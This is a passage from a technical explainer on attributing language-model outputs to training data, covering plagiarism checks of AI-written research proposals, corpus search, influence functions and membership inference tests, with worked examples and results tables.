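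Gupta and Pruthi also tested software on proposals deliberately plagiarised from known papers using GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was given a proposal and its source together, it detected the copying in 89.0% of cases. When it first had to find the source with an academic search engine, its detection rate fell to 68.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 88.8% to 51.3%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a research search tool, caught none of the 36 proposals they received. The main difficulty was therefore finding the source rather than comparing it with the proposal.

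High detection rates can also be misleading. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise 95 recent papers as new proposals, four times each. At most 2% of the six-word sequences in each disguised proposal also appeared in the original paper. The researchers gave each checking program a disguised proposal and a pool of up to 20 papers that included the source, then repeated the test without the source.

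| Program | Rejected with the source in the pool (of 380) | Named the source | Rejected with the source removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check from an earlier idea-writing system | 380 | 379 | 359 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 362 | 31 |
| ClaimNov (Liu, Zhao and colleagues' own) | 367 | 366 | 18 |

The first program appears perfect when the source is present, but it still rejects almost everything after the source is removed, so it was evidently responding to general similarity. Gupta and Pruthi had used the same system to write most of their proposals. In that work, with an older model as the judge, the check discarded only about 1% of proposals. ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims, looks for earlier papers that make each one, and gives the matches to a judge. Its verdict usually changed when the source was removed, as an auditor should want from any matching tool. But retrieval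 from a pool of 20 papers is almost trivial, so the result doesn't solve the problem that Gupta and Pruthi identified.

Finding the source of a single claim was also harder than finding the source of a whole paper. Liu, Zhao and colleagues collected 160 cases in which a reviewer complained that one contribution of a submitted paper was already in earlier work. ClaimNov ranked that earlier work first in only 21% of them, again from about 20 candidates. Choosing the paper whose embedding was closest to that of the whole proposal did better, at 37%.

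A model's idea can closely match a text in its training data without being borrowed from it. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that language models commit "automated plagiarism" by recycling ideas from their training data without credit, whatever the researcher using them intends. That may be true in many cases, but a match alone can't establish it. The system behind most of Gupta and Pruthi's proposals began by retrieving papers on the topic, so the model could have taken an idea from those papers rather than its training data. Overlap in subject is even weaker evidence, because in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) only 10.5% of AI-generated ideas had a research question absent from the papers the system started from.

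Models and people can also arrive at the same idea independently. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had Sonnet write 3,000 proposals based on 30 conference papers. Another model judged that 407 of them contained a contribution that was missing from the closest earlier papers but present in papers published after Sonnet's training had ended. Sonnet can't have copied those later papers, though the search may have missed an earlier source. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that a human team won praise for an idea that The AI Scientist, a system that carries out and writes up research by itself, had already produced. It also acknowledges that the system can write a paper without noticing that someone has explored the idea before. Because ideas can recur independently, a shared idea is weaker evidence of copying than a shared mistake.

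### Searching without the corpus

Few developers release their training data, so most auditors can search only the open web. A web search for model A's date would return the newspaper article, which appeared after training had ended, and would miss any page deleted since the crawl. Some of the pages it returned might have copied the date from model A. Search engines may also leave out results for efficiency or profit, as Liu and colleagues note in the OLMoTrace paper. Much post-training data was never on the web. If Ai2's staff had searched only the web for the false cutoff date, they might well have missed the fine-tuning examples that contained it.

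A failed web search is less informative than a failed search of the full training corpus. If a phrase isn't in the corpus, the model didn't learn it word for word from there, but a phrase that isn't on the web today may still have been in the corpus. The researcher Marone told Ai2 that open models had allowed his team to state with confidence "what was or wasn't in the training data", although analysing so much text remained difficult. An auditor with the full corpus can also count how many documents contain a phrase, which is a much better guide to how distinctive it is than the number of web results.

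Researchers can also search a different model's corpus. Anthropic had studied how Claude adds 36 and 59 by examining the model's internal workings. GeekWire reports that Ai2 researchers then found the same sum, with its answer, several times in their own training data. The researchers suggested that a model might be repeating an answer it has seen, since companies train on similar text. Claude may well have seen the sum, but its presence in Ai2's data is only indirect evidence, and a model that has seen an answer can still work it out.

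A developer can allow a proper search of its corpus without publishing it. Jiacheng Liu told VentureBeat that OLMoTrace works for any model whose training data is available, and that companies with closed models could run it internally. An outside auditor could then submit the model's answers and receive the matching passages, but would have to trust that the company had searched all of its data.

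## Influence functions and the documents that changed an output

A passage can match a model's answer without having affected it. Some researchers therefore count a document as a source only if retraining the model without it would change the answer.

This view has the advantage that retraining can prove a claim about a source wrong. It also covers answers that appear nowhere in the training text. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that require multiplying and then adding, but none that require adding and then multiplying. They tested the models on 200 problems of the missing kind, which a search of the corpus would not have found. When one model had just begun to solve these problems, they continued its training with part of the material removed. The model went on to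 solve 148 of the 200 when the removed part was random, but none when they removed the worked examples, which show each step of a calculation. Part of this effect may be due to layout, because the worked examples had the same format as the test.

Influence scores can also guide changes to a model. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text about hazardous biology and scored each token for its effect on a biosecurity exam. They then retrained the model without the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens. Its loss (a measure of error) on the exam rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random tenth.

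On this view, a page such as the railway history can be a source without mentioning the bridge. Whether influential documents usually state the claim is a separate question.

### From retraining to a formula

Researchers call the influence of a single document its leave-one-out effect:

leave-one-out effect = measurement after retraining without the document − original measurement

The measurement is usually the model's loss on the answer, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. If removing the tourist page cut the probability of "1874" from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss would rise by 0.69. A positive effect therefore means the document made the answer more likely.

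Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the statistician Frank Hampel's 1974 work, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017.

The derivation, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, set out, reduces a document's weight in training gradually instead of deleting it at once. Suppose training finds the model weights *θ* that minimise *L*, the average loss over *N* documents. To reduce the part played by document *k*, subtract a fraction *ε* of its own loss, *ℓ*:

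*L*(*θ*) − *ε* × *ℓ*(*θ*)

At *ε* = 0 the document counts in full, and at *ε* = 1/*N* it has no effect at all. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so the best weights satisfy:

∇*L*(*θ*) − *ε* × ∇*ℓ*(*θ*) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each weight. As *ε* grows, the weights have to move to keep the two terms equal. Differentiating with respect to *ε*, at *ε* = 0, shows how fast they move:

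*H* × d*θ*/d*ε* = ∇*ℓ*, and therefore d*θ*/d*ε* = *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ*

Removing the document completely means increasing *ε* by 1/*N*, so the weights move by about (1/*N*) × *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ*. Multiplying this by the gradient of the query's loss gives the change in the answer:

estimated leave-one-out effect = (1/*N*) × ∇*q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ∇*q* | Query gradient: how the loss on the answer changes as each weight changes (the ᵀ turns the list on its side so that the multiplication gives one number) |
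| *H* | Hessian: a table of how each slope of the average training loss changes as each weight changes |
| *H*⁻¹ | Inverse Hessian: converts a push on the weights into the distance they move |
| ∇*ℓ* | Training gradient: how the loss on the document changes as each weight changes |
| *N* | Number of training documents |

A document's influence score is high when training on the document and training on the answer would change the weights in similar ways. The inverse Hessian emphasizes directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, because the rest of the corpus only weakly constrains the weights there.

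### An example with four numbers

Suppose the documents are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model has a single weight, *θ*, which is also its answer. If the loss on each number *x* is ½(*θ* − *x*)², training sets *θ* to the mean, 3. Without the 6, the mean is 2, so the true shift in the answer from removing that document is −1.

For the estimate, the slope of the loss on 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The Hessian is 1, and the query gradient is also 1 because the measurement is *θ* itself. The formula gives ¼ × 1 × (−3) = −0.75.

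| Removed | True shift of the mean | Influence estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| 3 and 6 together | −1.50 | −0.75 |

The estimate is too small because it applies the starting rate of change to the whole removal. As the 6 loses weight, the other three numbers make up more of the average, and the mean falls faster. Its rate of fall increases from 3 per unit of *ε* at the start to 5.33 by the end.

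The error does little harm when only one number is removed, because every estimate is exactly three-quarters of the true shift and the ranking is therefore correct. With a million numbers, the error would be one part in a million. The last row is more worrying. Although removing the 3 alone changes nothing, removing it along with the 6 produces a shift 50% larger than removing the 6 alone.

### Making the calculation affordable

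A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries. No computer can store a matrix that large, let alone invert it, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

The crudest alternative, gradient similarity (GradSim), leaves out the Hessian and just compares the training gradient with the query gradient. TrackStar multiplies each gradient by random matrices to compress it into far fewer numbers, which roughly preserves the comparisons between gradients. It then estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together, and scales them to the same magnitude so that a few documents with huge gradients don't dominate every ranking. A developer can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for later questions.

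Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC, uses the fact that a layer's gradient for each token is the product of two short lists of numbers, one giving the layer's input and the other giving how the loss depends on its output. K-FAC summarises how each list varies across the training data and combines the two summaries. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact curvature table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two summaries have 34 million. A variant, EK-FAC, corrects the result with another pass over the data.

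All of these methods use only the finished model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates the derivative through the whole training run. It starts from the query gradient at the final weights and works backwards one update at a time. At each update, it records how much every document in that batch affected the final answer, then calculates how the answer depends on the weights before the update. Adding up a document's contributions gives its exact derivative, with no Hessian to approximate. Using that derivative to predict the effect of removing the document still means extrapolating along a straight line, as in the example with four numbers.

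| Method | What the auditor needs | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GradSim | Final weights, candidate documents | One gradient per document and per query |
| TrackStar | The same | The same, plus a pass to estimate curvature and storage for compressed gradients |
| EK-FAC | The same | The same as GradSim, plus two passes to estimate curvature |
| SOURCE (divides the run into a few segments and treats each as uniform) | Several intermediate versions of the model | A curvature estimate for each version |
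| MAGIC | The means to repeat the run exactly, including the order of the data | Three to five times the cost of training, for every query |

An auditor who can only read a model's answers can't use any of these methods. Quirke and colleagues note that models such as Llama and Qwen are released only in final form, so an auditor can apply the methods that track training only to their own fine-tuning.

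Even the less demanding methods require a great deal of computation on a full corpus. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their software in *dattri-LLM* using EK-FAC on a 7-billion-parameter model, and scored about 84 passages of 512 tokens per second on four processors. At that speed, scoring Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text would take more than four years, or about six days on 1,024 processors if the work divided perfectly. Sindlinger and colleagues instead scored a sample of 5 million sentences, but a sample may leave out the document that changed the output.

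The computation MAGIC requires grows with the number of answers. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce it by combining several queries in one backward pass and estimating the separate scores from a few of these combinations. On an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, this method was more accurate than other ways of using the same number of passes.

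### How well the estimates predict retraining

In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team examined the high-scoring documents and concluded that the scores mostly reflected surface features of the text rather than its meaning. Retraining a model of that size hundreds of times to check the scores was infeasible.

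Researchers now usually test influence methods on smaller models with the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model and record how its loss changes on a test passage. After many repetitions, they calculate the rank correlation between the actual changes and those the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

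Quirke and colleagues did this with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Liu and colleagues did a harder test on a much shorter training run of 16 updates. They removed each of 50 passages in turn and correlated the resulting changes with the scores.

| Method | GPT-2, random groups removed (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, single passages removed (Liu and colleagues) | Olmo 3 7B, single passages removed (Liu and colleagues) |
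| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.77 | Exceeded the disk limit |
| AdamW-influence (on a sample of the weights) | – | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.83 | Exceeded the memory limit |

The first three methods and MAGIC rank in the same order in both GPT-2 tests, and the methods that follow training more closely are more accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom had already reported a score of 0.97 for MAGIC on Gemma-2B, a model about 16 times as large as GPT-2, after removing 1% of its fine-tuning data. The older methods did no better than guessing in that test. MAGIC became less accurate when they removed as much as 20% of the data, as one would expect of a straight-line prediction.

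AdamW-influence also follows the training run, but corrects a mistaken assumption in earlier methods of this type. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that those methods assume each update is simply proportional to the current gradient. Most developers use AdamW, an algorithm that also averages in earlier gradients and rescales the update for each weight. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation on GPT-2 from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried (the learning rate sets the size of each update), and on Llama 3.2-1B from 0.33 to 0.67. But at a learning rate twelve times higher, the corrected method's correlation on Llama was only 0.28. Accuracy also falls as the number of updates after a document increases, because the errors from each update accumulate.

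Numerical growth over long training runs is a serious problem for anyone tracing a claim to pretraining. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to all 30,518 training updates of a model with 86 million parameters. The numbers in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per update. Over the whole run, even the lower rate compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, which is beyond what ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 retrainings for each run, neither correlation was distinguishable from chance.

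MAGIC did very well over short stretches of training, scoring between 0.86 and 0.99 in four windows of 100 updates on a model with 152 million parameters. So a developer can use it to find which documents in a recent stretch of training changed an answer. There is no good evidence that MAGIC would find the tourist page if the page came early in model A's training.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the methods that need less computation on models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence with a particular grammatical pattern and retrained. When they removed sentences with words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy on that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then checked whether the removed sentences were among those with the highest influence on answers that only the model trained on the full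 data got right. K-FAC did best. Up to 86% of its top ten sentences had the right pattern for phrases like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself".

The other 70% aren't all mistakes. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such sentences by removal, as Sindlinger and colleagues describe. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern itself lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number at random. Influence scores can therefore identify useful groups of documents even when they are a poor guide to any one document.

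### Models that never reach a minimum

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the weights are at it. A language model's loss has many minima and flat regions, and developers usually stop training before the weights reach a minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downward in some directions. The usual remedy is to adjust the Hessian, for example by adding a constant to its diagonal, but this also changes what the formula estimates.

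Dai and colleagues explain that, for neural networks, the influence function formula approximates the "proximal Bregman response function" rather than the result of retraining. Juhan Bae and colleagues identified this target in 2022. It is roughly how the trained model would respond if its developer reduced the document's weight and continued training while keeping the model close to its present weights and predictions. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from this work that researchers should define what they want to measure before they judge an estimate of it.

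That is a reasonable defence of the formula, and a developer who wants to adjust an existing model may care most about how that model would respond. But the defence doesn't address a publisher's claim that the model could not have given an answer without its book, which is a claim about what the model would output if it were retrained without the book.

In another reply, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the derivative through a training run approaches the influence formula as training continues, even when the loss has many valleys. In a small experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 90%. But the proof requires the run to settle into a valley, with updates that shrink in a particular way, so it doesn't apply to a model whose developer stopped training early.

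The formula also gives a document the same score whether it came first or last in training. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found evidence that timing matters. They measured how far each example moved a model's weights toward their final values. Literary texts had a larger effect early in training, and science and technology texts had a larger effect later.

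### Two training runs on the same data

Retraining on the same documents can produce a different model, because the starting weights and the order of the data are usually random. If a model's answer changes when it is retrained without a document, the change may therefore be due to chance. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from influence functions and two related methods also vary considerably when only the order of the training data changes.

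Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one document from a large corpus slightly changes the range of models that training could produce. A single retraining can't reveal such a small change, but an average over many runs can. They also recommend looking beyond the average. In one of their examples, removing a data point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

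Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by studying one particular model. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so any change in the output must come from the change in the documents. This method suits an auditor who wants to know why model A gave the wrong date, but only someone with the developer's records can repeat the run.

When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new ranking of text blocks was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations of at most 0.09. The tourist page might matter in one run because it came after the archive's page, and matter much less in another. A high score from a single run is therefore weak evidence that the page would mislead other models.

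### Documents that act together

Model A might still output 1874 if any one of the three copies of the wrong date were removed from its training data, so each copy could have a leave-one-out effect near zero. Someone who checked the copies one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard formula doesn't solve this because it estimates a group's effect by adding up its members' scores, which leaves out any interaction between them, as with the 3 and the 6. The paper proposes a correction. In principle, the Shapley value, a method from game theory, would account for interactions fully by averaging a document's contribution over every possible selection of the other documents. This requires retraining the model on every subset of the corpus, as Quirke and colleagues point out, and even forty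 documents have more than a trillion subsets.

Choosing groups of documents beforehand and testing each group as a unit takes less computation. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the patterns for whole families of text, such as worked examples or computer code, persisted across runs even though the rankings of single blocks did not. Ranking the four families by how common they were among the highest-scoring blocks gave the same order as ranking them by how much damage their removal did. With only four families, the two orders would match by chance once in 24 times.

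For the bridge, the natural group to remove is every page that copied the date from the blog. The influence scores don't show which pages are copies, so the developer would first have to identify them by comparing the pages' text and links.

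## Membership inference and whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour, without access to the corpus, whether a text was in the training data. That question has only one answer, whereas a ranking of influential documents can change almost completely when a developer repeats the training with a different random seed.

For many disputes, it is enough to know whether a text was in the training data. If the county archive wants to know whether a developer used its pages, it doesn't have to show that the pages changed any of the model's answers. The same is true for a patient who suspects that a company trained a chatbot on medical records. Most of the tests need only the probabilities a model assigns to a text, which are easier to obtain than the model's weights.

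Membership tests are also easier to check than influence scores. A researcher can add thousands of chosen documents to a single training run, hold back similar ones and count the test's mistakes, without having to retrain the model with each document removed in turn.

### Measuring how probable a text is

The simplest membership test measures a model's loss on a text and treats a low loss as a sign that the model trained on it. One variant, zlib, compares the loss with the size of the text after file compression, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Another, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, for example the bottom 20%.

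On their own, these scores mostly reflect how predictable a text is. A model may give a standard legal disclaimer a low loss without having seen that particular copy. The archive's page about the bridge is full of unusual names and figures, so its loss may be high even for a model trained on it.

A reference model helps to correct for this. It should resemble the suspect model but not have trained on the text. The auditor subtracts one score from the other:

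reference ratio = average log-probability per token under the suspect model − the same average under the reference model

Suppose the archive's page has an average log-probability of −3.10 under model A and −3.15 under the reference model, while a disclaimer averages −1.20 under both. The disclaimer is far more probable than the page, but only the page is more probable under model A than under the reference model.

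A stronger version, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), uses many reference models. Each is trained on a random half of a pool of documents, so about half of the models were trained on any given document. The auditor compares those models' losses on the document with the losses of the other models, then checks which group the suspect model's loss fits better.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to test how well this works. When the models trained on their data once, as is common in large training runs, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Going from 128 reference models to 256 made almost no difference, so a shortage of reference models doesn't explain the weak results. The attack worked better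 when data was repeated, with an AUC of 0.744 for a small model trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it.

### What a false positive costs

Researchers often report a test's AUC, but anyone accusing a developer needs to know the false-positive rate. Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data. The test detects 3.8% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of the non-members. It will flag about 8 members and 998 non-members, so fewer than one accusation in a hundred will be correct. If half of the documents were members, 79% of the accusations would be correct.

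To state this rate for a particular text, the auditor has to know how the model would have scored the text without training on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can't find this out for a commercial model, because they don't have the corpus and couldn't afford to retrain the model. Auditors instead estimate the rate from other texts that the model can't have seen, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those texts resemble the one in dispute.

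Early evaluations chose their members (texts in the training data) and non-members badly. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023. Tests on collections like this reached AUCs of around 0.8, but a reader could also have separated many of the texts without using the model, since an article about a 2023 election can't date from 2016. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) gives two other reasons the two groups may differ. Researchers may collect them in slightly different ways, and even groups that match on average may contain outliers that are easy to tell apart.

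Choosing texts from a narrower window around the training cutoff reduces the difference in date between supposed members and non-members. Some researchers compared scientific papers from the month before a model's cutoff with papers from the month after. But a developer may have downloaded the papers long before the official cutoff, in which case none of the supposed members were in the training data.

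An author could also compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was equally likely. A model that had not trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan pages. In the same way, a test comparing the blog's date for the bridge with other dates would wrongly suggest that model A had trained on the blog rather than only on the copies.

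Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence that a text was in the training data. One comes from random marks that the owner plants before publication, and the other from a model reproducing a long passage word for word. The second is weaker than they suggest, since a model can reproduce a passage after training only on scattered fragments of it.

### Accuracy on matched documents

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer comparison from the public training data of OLMo 2. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. A classifier given only the texts then did no better than guessing.

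Across 18 membership tests on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the best average AUC was 0.68. Two tests tied at that score, including zlib, one of the simplest. On pretraining text alone, zlib averaged only 0.59. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the texts from inside and outside the training data, some AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42. A shift that large could make a test that performs no better than chance look excellent.

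Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, assigned membership at random. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, using Ai2's original data order. Before starting, they paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 pairs to insert in place of some of the original data. Ai2's released model had trained on the same data apart from these replacements, so it was a nearly ideal reference.

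For 4,832 of the pairs, the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. It gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of these pairs, but the average advantage was only about 2% per token. Without a reference model, the average log-probability had an AUC of 0.519. With Ai2's model as the reference, the AUC rose to 0.767, but the test detected only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. These are the rates used in the screening example above. No outside auditor would have such a good reference. A more realistic reference, trained on the same data in a different order, did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.745.

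The type of document mattered a great deal. With a separate threshold for each type, the test detected 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised the figure for papers to 12.5%. Repetition mattered too:

| Copies of a paper in the training data | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
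| --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The percentages for repeated papers are rough, because only about 100 pairs were available at each level and the threshold depended on only one or two unseen papers. Still, a text that appears in many places on the web should be much easier to test than one that appears once.

Later training didn't remove the evidence. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the steps that turn OLMo 2 into a chat model, and 89% of the average effect remained. However, the documents that stood out afterwards were often not the same ones as before.

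### Tests that need only text

Many commercial models return text without probabilities. A membership test can work around this by giving the model the opening of a document, collecting several continuations and measuring how many word sequences they share with the document's actual continuation. Another method, PETAL, estimates the probabilities. It uses a second model, whose probabilities are visible, to learn how a token's probability relates to the similarity between the predicted token and the actual one, then applies that relationship to the model being tested.

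Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a model has learned about a person or organisation, rather than whether it trained on a particular document. They give the model a name and a set of related names as clues, ask who the person is, and repeat the question with the clues in a different order. A classifier treats similar answers as evidence that the model had information about the person. For people, this version of the test reached an AUC of 0.97 on OpenLLaMA-7B, but two other versions did better at a 1% false-positive rate, which is another reason not to choose a test by its AUC.

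The high score may be partly due to how Zhu and Yang built the comparison. The members were real people from Wikipedia, with clues taken from each person's own article. Zhu and Yang made up the non-members by joining half of one name to half of another and taking each clue from a different article. A model might answer consistently about the real people partly because their clues fit together. Even a correct positive result wouldn't identify the document from which the model learned about the person.

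### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a collection, such as a publisher's catalogue, by pooling weak evidence from many documents. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average advantage of a member over its partner was 0.0221 in log-probability per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. For a single pair, the standard deviation is larger than the average advantage. Averaging 13 pairs divides the standard deviation by √13, to 0.0086, so the expected advantage is about 2.6 times the standard deviation. The test can then detect use of the collection about 80% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

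The number of documents the test needs depends heavily on the reference model. It needed 87 pairs when the reference model was the version of OLMo 2 that Ai2 had published from before this stage of training, which is the one an outsider could most easily obtain.

More documents don't help if the comparison group is wrong. The inserted documents included many scientific papers, which made other scientific papers more probable too. Papers that Banaei and colleagues had held back gained 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from its own inclusion. When they compared sets of 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A publisher of local histories would therefore need unseen local histories for comparison, not newspaper articles.

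### The November 2026 framework

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, combine tests of single documents and collections and set limits on their errors. The auditor splits each document into passages, calculates several membership scores for each passage, and combines the scores with a formula fitted to documents known to be in or out of the training data. The auditor then calculates a *p*-value for each passage, which is roughly the share of passages the model has not seen that score at least as high.

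The passages' *p*-values feed into a document score:

document score = average of cot(π × *p*) over the passages

An ordinary passage with *p* = 0.5 adds nothing to the total, while one with *p* = 0.001 adds about 318. A single passage with a very low *p* can therefore be enough to indicate that a long document was in the training data, which is useful if a model retains only a few parts of the document.

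Next, the auditor ranks the document against *n* similar documents that the developer is known not to have used:

document *p*-value = (1 + number of unused documents with at least as high a score) ÷ (*n* + 1)

If 1 of 99 unused documents scores at least as high as the tested document, the *p*-value is 0.02. For the collection, the program compares the distribution of scores with that of the unused documents. It then shuffles the labels many times to estimate how often a difference that large would arise by chance.

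To name individual documents, the auditor chooses what share of the named documents may be false accusations on average, say 10%. The program sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 10% of its rank divided by the number of documents tested. It names that document and all those before it. To name five documents in a collection of 100, the fifth smallest *p*-value must be at most 0.005. The auditor needs at least 199 unused documents for a *p*-value to be that small.

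Niu and colleagues tried this on collections of 30 to 100 documents. The last two columns show the results when half of the documents were members.

| Training data | AUC for one document | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Collections flagged | Members named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific papers, pretraining | 0.755 | 15.6% | about 75–100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic web text, fine-tuning | 0.848 | 15.2% | 97–100% | under 33% |
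| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning | 0.970 | 53% | 100% | about 75% |

The method often detects that a model was trained on a collection long before it can list the documents. Niu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data is easier to detect because the model sees it repeatedly. Repetition can't fully explain this, because the model trained on the synthetic text ten times but on the medical records only twice.

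The error limits hold only if any differences between the unused documents and the non-members under test are random. When Niu and colleagues used too many long answers for comparison in the medical case, the share of false accusations exceeded 10% in collections with few members. They propose using texts published after a model's release as non-members, which brings back the difference in date that inflated the early results. They acknowledge that correcting for such differences is an open problem. So their proofs don't overcome Zhang and colleagues' objection, because an auditor would still have to show that the unused documents differ only randomly from the non-members under test.

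### When the developer rewords the text

A developer who expects an audit may reword a text before training on it. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (January 2026) model this in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* as a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor has the disputed text and can query the model. The judge can't see the training data but must decide what score counts as proof.

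The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on five collections, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. Before fine-tuning, the tests identified the members no better than guessing. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with reworded text. Their program, SAGE, produced three rewordings of each section and kept the one that best preserved the meaning while sharing few words with the original. A second version also removed headings and other structure, and replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders. The prosecutor always tested the original wording.

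The researchers ran eight tests that query the model and, as a control, a ninth that uses only the words of the text. The results below are averages over the five collections, for a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute.

| Text used for fine-tuning | AUC, all eight tests | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate, all eight | AUC, reference-model test | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate, reference-model test |
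| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.68 | 5% | 0.88 | 17% |
| Reworded | 0.58 | 2% | 0.71 | 6% |
| Reworded, with structure and facts removed | 0.53 | 1% | 0.60 | 2% |

Even on the original text, the best test missed more than four-fifths of the members. Rewording did little harm to the models' answers, which language models acting as judges rated about as highly as those of models trained on the originals. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, however, AUCs stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 despite the rewording. They argue that the scores shift too much for a fixed threshold to be reliable, and that membership tests are insufficient as the only evidence in a copyright case.

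That conclusion is sound for the tests Ertan and colleagues tried. A prosecutor could also reword the disputed text in several ways and combine the test results, but Ertan and colleagues leave this to future work. Some of the missed detections are strictly correct, because the model was trained on a rewording and not on the original words.

### Palimpsestic membership inference

A developer who wants to know whether another model descends from its own can avoid searching for suitable non-members. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order in which the developer presented the training data. Language models tend to retain recent training examples better than earlier ones, though traces of the earlier ones remain, much as older text often remains visible on a palimpsest, a parchment that someone has erased and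 written on again.

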